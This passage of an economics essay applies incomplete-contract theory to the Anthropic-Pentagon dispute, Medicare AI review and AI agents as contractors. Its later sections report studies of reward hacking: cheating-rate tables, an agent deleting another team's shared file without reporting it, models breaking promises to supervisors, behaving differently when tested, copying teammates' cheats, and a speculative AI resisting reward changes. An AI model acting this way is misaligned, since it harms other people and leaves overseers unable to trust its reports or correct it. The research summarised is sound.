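The dispute was about control, not the quality of Claude, and Anthropic saved no money by refusing. A promise of "any lawful use" gives the government the right to decide on every use the law permits, including uses nobody thought of when the parties signed. Anthropic wanted to exclude two kinds of use. Even with those exclusions, somebody would have to decide what counts as "mass surveillance" in a doubtful case. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that who decides is the main difference between Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's agreement defines similar limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets.

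### Is it hold-up?

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny use the idea of hold-up to argue against private armies and a private foreign service. Wars and diplomatic crises create situations that no one foresaw when writing the contract, and a company that owned the army could refuse to act until the government gave it better terms. Hegseth made a similar complaint, writing that the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

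There is some evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on it so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. Hegseth allowed six months to move to another provider, which is a long time in a war. But OpenAI was ready to take the work, so the Pentagon was less tied to its supplier than the government is in the 1997 model.

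It is less clear that Anthropic exploited this dependence. It did not raise its price or add restrictions once the military relied on Claude, and it was the Pentagon that asked for new terms. But a buyer may learn how much a restriction matters only through use, and an army in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a court to interpret a contract. The theory supports the Pentagon's wish to hold the residual control rights over military tools, though the ordinary way to get those rights is to buy from a vendor willing to sell them.

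The designation not only changed the Pentagon's supplier but also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the Pentagon. In the 1997 model, the government can decline an improvement or replace a manager, but it cannot damage the manager's business with others. A vendor that expects such treatment has less reason to build products for the military, so hold-up by the buyer can discourage investment too. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticised the appeals ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty. The government says it acted to protect military systems and not to win a bargain, and the appeals court accepted that the risk was real enough to justify the exclusion.

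The 1997 paper's case for private weapons makers may not extend to AI, even though innovation matters a great deal in both. A government that buys a missile owns it and decides when to fire it, but an AI vendor usually keeps the model, updates it and can block requests. Even if the contract gives the government the right to decide how the model is used, the vendor may still be able to refuse in practice. OpenAI, for example, says it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps control of its own safety software. Tillipman points out that nobody knows whether a lawful request or that software would prevail if the two conflicted.

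### What in-house provision would mean

A government can bring AI in-house to different degrees. CMS could employ its own clinicians to decide on treatment and give them software bought for a flat fee. Nobody would then earn more by refusing treatment, but the vendor would still own the model behind the software. An agency that also wants to control the model can run an open one on its own machines, so that no vendor can withdraw or alter it. The 16 graphics processors recommended for running Kimi K2, an open model, are a small purchase for a defence ministry.

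Public bodies can train models too. In 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters. Its release doesn't show that a public model would do a public task better than a vendor's model, and no study seems to compare the two the way the Stockholm study compared ambulances.

Hart and colleagues' reasoning about weapons suggests a compromise in which companies develop the models and the government buys a copy and runs it. The companies would keep their reason to innovate, and the government could decide on uses that the contract did not cover. But the government would still depend on the companies for the next version. It would also have to test each model before accepting it, and a model's behaviour in unusual situations is harder to test than a missile's range.

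Testing takes staff who understand the technology. CMS chose its six companies from 66 applicants, according to EFF, and launched the pilot even though one of the six had told the agency its software was not ready. CMS spotted missing letters within weeks of the launch, partly because the older contractors sent it regular status reports. EFF also asked for any accuracy and bias tests of the companies' software, and says important questions about the AI systems remain unanswered. CMS may have tests it has not yet released. An agency that cannot judge a vendor's model would also struggle to choose and maintain its own, so weak expertise alone is not a reason to outsource.

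### Decisions that should stay public whatever the quality

In the 1997 model, who provides a service matters only because ownership affects cost and quality. Some philosophers disagree. Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argued in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) that public officials must carry out certain acts themselves, such as punishing criminals, because only officials who answer to the political community can act in its name. On this view, a private prison would be wrong even if it were cheaper and better run.

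The objection has some force against WISeR. Hanson reports that GAO concluded the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the companies. Most people would object to paying a judge for each conviction, even if the judge never convicted an innocent person, because defendants are entitled to a judge with no stake in the result. A patient could likewise object to a reviewer who earns money only from refusals, even if the refusals are accurate.

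Defenders of delegation can reply that the companies apply rules made by public bodies and that patients can still appeal. Private insurers have also decided Medicare claims for years, so anyone who objects to all private decisions would have to object to much of the existing system. These points answer the broad objection well, but they do not justify paying companies for refusing treatment, which CMS could stop doing without taking the work away from them. Public ownership would not fully meet the objection either, because a government-owned model could refuse treatment without any official taking responsibility.

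Both sides in the Pentagon dispute can appeal to the principle that elected governments should decide how to wage war and when to conduct surveillance. That principle counts against giving a vendor a veto. But a company that declines to supply a service is not making the decision for the country, as long as the government can buy it elsewhere. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should set the limits instead of contracts, because a contract binds only those who sign it and the government can renegotiate it out of public view.

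## Where does the comparison fail when the contractor is an AI agent?

In the cases so far, the contractor has been a company. But a company can also give work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agent makes many small decisions that no instruction covers, much as a private prison warden does.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

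The best argument for treating the agent itself as a contractor comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's actions during training. The designer of a reward function, like the drafter of a contract, cannot foresee every situation and so leaves out things that people care about. Designers also leave out what nobody knows how to make a machine learn, much as contracts omit what no court could verify. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

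One remedy from contract theory is "selling the firm to the agent". If the agent's unspecified decisions matter most, the agent should own the business and bear the consequences. For an AI system, that means a reward based on the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for advertising revenue and penalised for bad publicity. The 1997 model shows the limits of this remedy. A private prison company already owns the business, and it cuts quality because the harm doesn't reduce its profits. A photo tagger rewarded for revenue would likewise ignore any harm that cost the network nothing. To remove this problem entirely, the designer would have to give the machine the true human utility function, and specifying that function was the original problem.

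The other remedy, weakening the reward, applies when only part of a job is measurable. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them for test scores, because a bonus for scores draws effort away from what the test doesn't measure. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward it for speed but not for letting other drivers in, so the designer may have to weaken the reward for speed. This resembles the case for public ownership in the 1997 model, where public employees cut quality less partly because they keep less of the saving.

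### How often agents cheat

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). The security startup Gray Swan began publishing reward hacking rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

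| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This looks a lot like quality shading, because the agent did what it was asked to do and the harm fell on somebody else. But Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring program and crossing forbidden boundaries, which are closer to breach of contract, so its rates mix the two. The rates are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself,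 though it sells private ones to AI developers.

### The agent keeps none of the savings

The contractor in the 1997 model cuts quality because it keeps the money it saves. An AI agent keeps none of the savings, so its shortcuts must have another source, most likely reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an AI agent attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any shortcuts that the grader mistakenly scores highly.

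Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, which taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor. With a late snapshot, the first copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. With an earlier snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour more later in training. Because o3 is an old model and these snapshots were never products, the results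 are weak evidence of how often current agents break promises. They are good evidence that training can lead a model to put what it believes is rewarded ahead of a promise, without any profit motive.

An AI agent has no profit motive, so it has no reason to make cuts that only save money, unless its training rewarded thrift. But the lack of a profit motive also removes a limit on cutting quality. The contractor in the 1997 model stops looking for savings when the effort costs more than it brings in, while a shortcut that takes the agent no effort is worth learning if it raises the score at all.

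Suppose that in the earlier worked example, 4√e is the measured gain from shortcuts and e/2 is the unmeasured damage. The contractor stopped at e = 4. If effort is free, the best level is 16, and beyond that each shortcut does more harm than good. Training that counts only the gain would push past 16, and at e = 64 the damage would cancel the whole gain. The 1997 model rules this out by assumption. In practice, training ends at some point, and developers can penalise shortcuts they notice.

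The comparison partly holds if we replace the contractor's profit with the score an AI agent was trained to maximize. Both the agent and the contractor pursue what is measured, so the model still predicts that unmeasured quality will suffer. But its prediction that ownership changes the incentive to cut quality does not carry over, because buying an agent does not change what its training rewarded.

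### No later bargain to work for

In the 1997 model, people work on improvements because they expect to bargain over the gains later. A public employee's share of those gains depends on λ, which measures how hard the employee is to replace. An AI agent does not bargain over pay, and a bonus next year cannot change how hard it works today. A firm that keeps a copy of the agent, its instructions and its notes would lose nothing by replacing it, so λ would be zero. The model predicts that an employee with λ at zero puts no effort into improvements. Agents do such work anyway, so λ cannot explain their effort.

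In the worked example, public ownership did much worse when the employee was easy to replace. An easily replaced AI agent would not cause that loss, so quality loss should be less likely when a firm runs its own agents.

But the bargaining may move to the people around the agent. A vendor's engineers decide whether to adapt a model to one customer's needs, and the customer's staff decide how much time to spend writing instructions and tests for it. Both groups care what they will gain from this work, so λ still applies to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a more speculative case, in which an advanced AI system resists changes to its reward function and has to be "bought out". The original reward function would then set the terms of the new deal, as an old contract does when two companies renegotiate.

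### Copies, tests and retraining

A government can't put the same prison warden through the same riot repeatedly, but the buyer of an AI agent can come close to this by giving identical copies the same task and changing one detail at a time. Efroni planted detectable shortcuts in a standard set of coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without a human or AI judge. With tests like this, a buyer can prove some aspects of quality that would otherwise be hidden.

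Developers can also alter an agent in ways that no employer can alter a person. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Both abilities make lasting quality loss less likely, provided that the tests resemble the real work and the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The second condition is doubtful. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. They also warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in that setting.

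Copying an AI agent also copies its faults. A bad warden harms one prison, while a flaw in a popular model appears wherever firms use it. Agents that work together can also pick up one another's shortcuts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent among those who had not.

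A contracting company's employees are different people, and some of them may object to a shortcut. This distinguishes the company from a team of agents, although the team arguably still resembles a company more than it does a single warden, since human staff also copy each other's shortcuts.

### Who controls an agent that works in-house?

In the 1997 model, a buyer that brings work in-house also gets the residual control rights. But an AI agent can work inside a firm, on the firm's files and under its managers, while the AI model behind it belongs to a vendor. The vendor can update the model, restrict its uses or withdraw it, as the Pentagon found with Claude. The firm's agent can therefore get worse without any decision by the firm, so quality loss is more likely than the term "in-house" suggests.

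Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse a related conflict with the same theory of incomplete contracts. Their subject is an agent that operates a person's account on a platform, for instance by comparing products and placing orders on a shopping site. The user may do all this by hand, so the question is who decides whether an agent may do it instead. They compare three regimes:

- Under platform control, the platform can block any agent. The user and the agent's provider therefore invest too little in making it work well, since the platform could shut it out afterwards or demand a share of the gains.
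- Under user control, the user has a protected right to use an agent. That encourages investment, but the provider does not bear all the harm that the agent does to the platform and other people.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as audit logs, limits on its rate of requests and a way for the user to revoke access. It can still refuse the rest.

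The three parties split the gains according to what each adds to every group it could join. Under this rule, the provider receives only a third of the benefit of making its agent less harmful, even when users have control. If $300 of safety work prevented $600 of harm, the provider would gain only $200 and would not do it. Certification is meant to strengthen this incentive. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, it does better than either extreme, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from a real dispute.

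The same reasoning applies to firms that build on a vendor's model, although Zhang and Xu do not extend it to them. Here the vendor takes the platform's role, and a firm that expects the model to change without notice will spend less on adapting its work to it. The firm could take control by running an open model, or settle for a conditional right, under which the vendor must keep an agreed version available while the firm meets stated safety rules. Certification works only for what an outsider can verify, so it would do little to prevent quality shading.

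This problem affects Hart and colleagues' approach less than the others. Their theory is about who holds the residual control rights, and the holder need not be the organisation where the work happens. A defender of the theory can treat the AI model, the computers and the firm's data as separate assets and ask who controls each one.

### Courts cannot penalise an agent

In the 1997 model, a contractor can cut only the quality that the contract leaves unwritten, because a court can enforce the rest. No court can fine an AI agent, which has no money and no career to protect. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, defines cheating in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as going outside the scope of a test or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five leading models it put through its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the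 UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Quality loss is therefore more likely than in the 1997 model, because an AI agent may break even the written terms.

Unwritten terms are even weaker when the contractor is an AI agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. The worker walks round a vase in the way, even though the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase. They concede that outside penalties seem hard to transfer to machines, so they propose building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss.

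The contract does bind the vendor, or the firm that deploys the agent, and either can be sued. This liability gives companies a reason to train agents better and to deny them dangerous permissions, such as the right to delete shared files. But it works only if someone notices the harm and can trace it, and the agent that emptied the build cache made both harder by leaving no report.

### Will AI make contracts more complete?

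AI might also reduce the problem by making detailed contracts cheaper to write. Rinehart (2025) makes this argument in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, basing it on *Contractibility Design* by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. *Contractibility Design* separates the cost of drafting a contract from the cost of proving a breach later. Even a tiny drafting cost keeps contracts vague. Suppose a contract recognises ten levels of performance and needs a rule to distinguish each pair. That takes 45 rules, and an eleventh level takes ten more, though it matters only in the few cases that fall between two neighbouring levels. The extra level would be worth adding if an AI system could draft the rules for almost nothing.

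Cheaper legal work can also make contracts less complete. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, points out that AI lowers the cost of going to court as well, so people may leave gaps in a contract and argue about them later. Thompson expects more complete contracts in large building projects, where every delay is expensive, and less complete ones for mass consumer goods. Rinehart notes that American states prohibit non-lawyers from drafting contracts for other people, and that courts may apply this rule to AI agents.

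The main difficulty in the 1997 model is proof. A longer contract would not help a government convince a judge that a particular prison guard is a bad one. Thompson doubted that AI would make checking or enforcement cheaper. That now looks too pessimistic about checking, because audits for model substitution have become so cheap, but it still seems right about matters of judgement such as a guard's use of force. More detailed terms could even do harm, because a contractor rewarded more precisely for measurable work has more reason to neglect work that nobody can measure, as teachers do when their pay depends on test scores.

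*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the related argument that AI favours central ownership. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. A café manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes should therefore own the café, since ownership rewards the effort of learning them. AI can turn such knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters handle much more data at once.

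In their model, central ownership is sure to be better if central direction makes a manager's effort valuable enough. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, and a manager working alone would get a fifth of the value that extra effort produces in partnership with headquarters. If headquarters can process information from only 50 cafés, central direction has to multiply the value of a manager's effort by about 2.4 to meet this condition. If headquarters can handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

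In the 1997 model, however, codifying knowledge weakens the case for in-house provision as long as people do the work. Once an employee's knowledge is in a database, the employee is easier to replace, so λ falls and the employee has less incentive to improve anything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentive to invest in their skills. The two models agree more closely if agents do the work, because agents need no such incentive. But the gains from central control might then go to the vendor that owns the AI model rather than to the firm that supplied the knowledge.

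The evidence for centralisation comes largely from older technology. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some knowledge to stay local, especially about rare cases with little data. They also think contracts will remain incomplete "even among machines", partly because the machines create new situations to plan for. Agents working far from headquarters may then need residual control rights.
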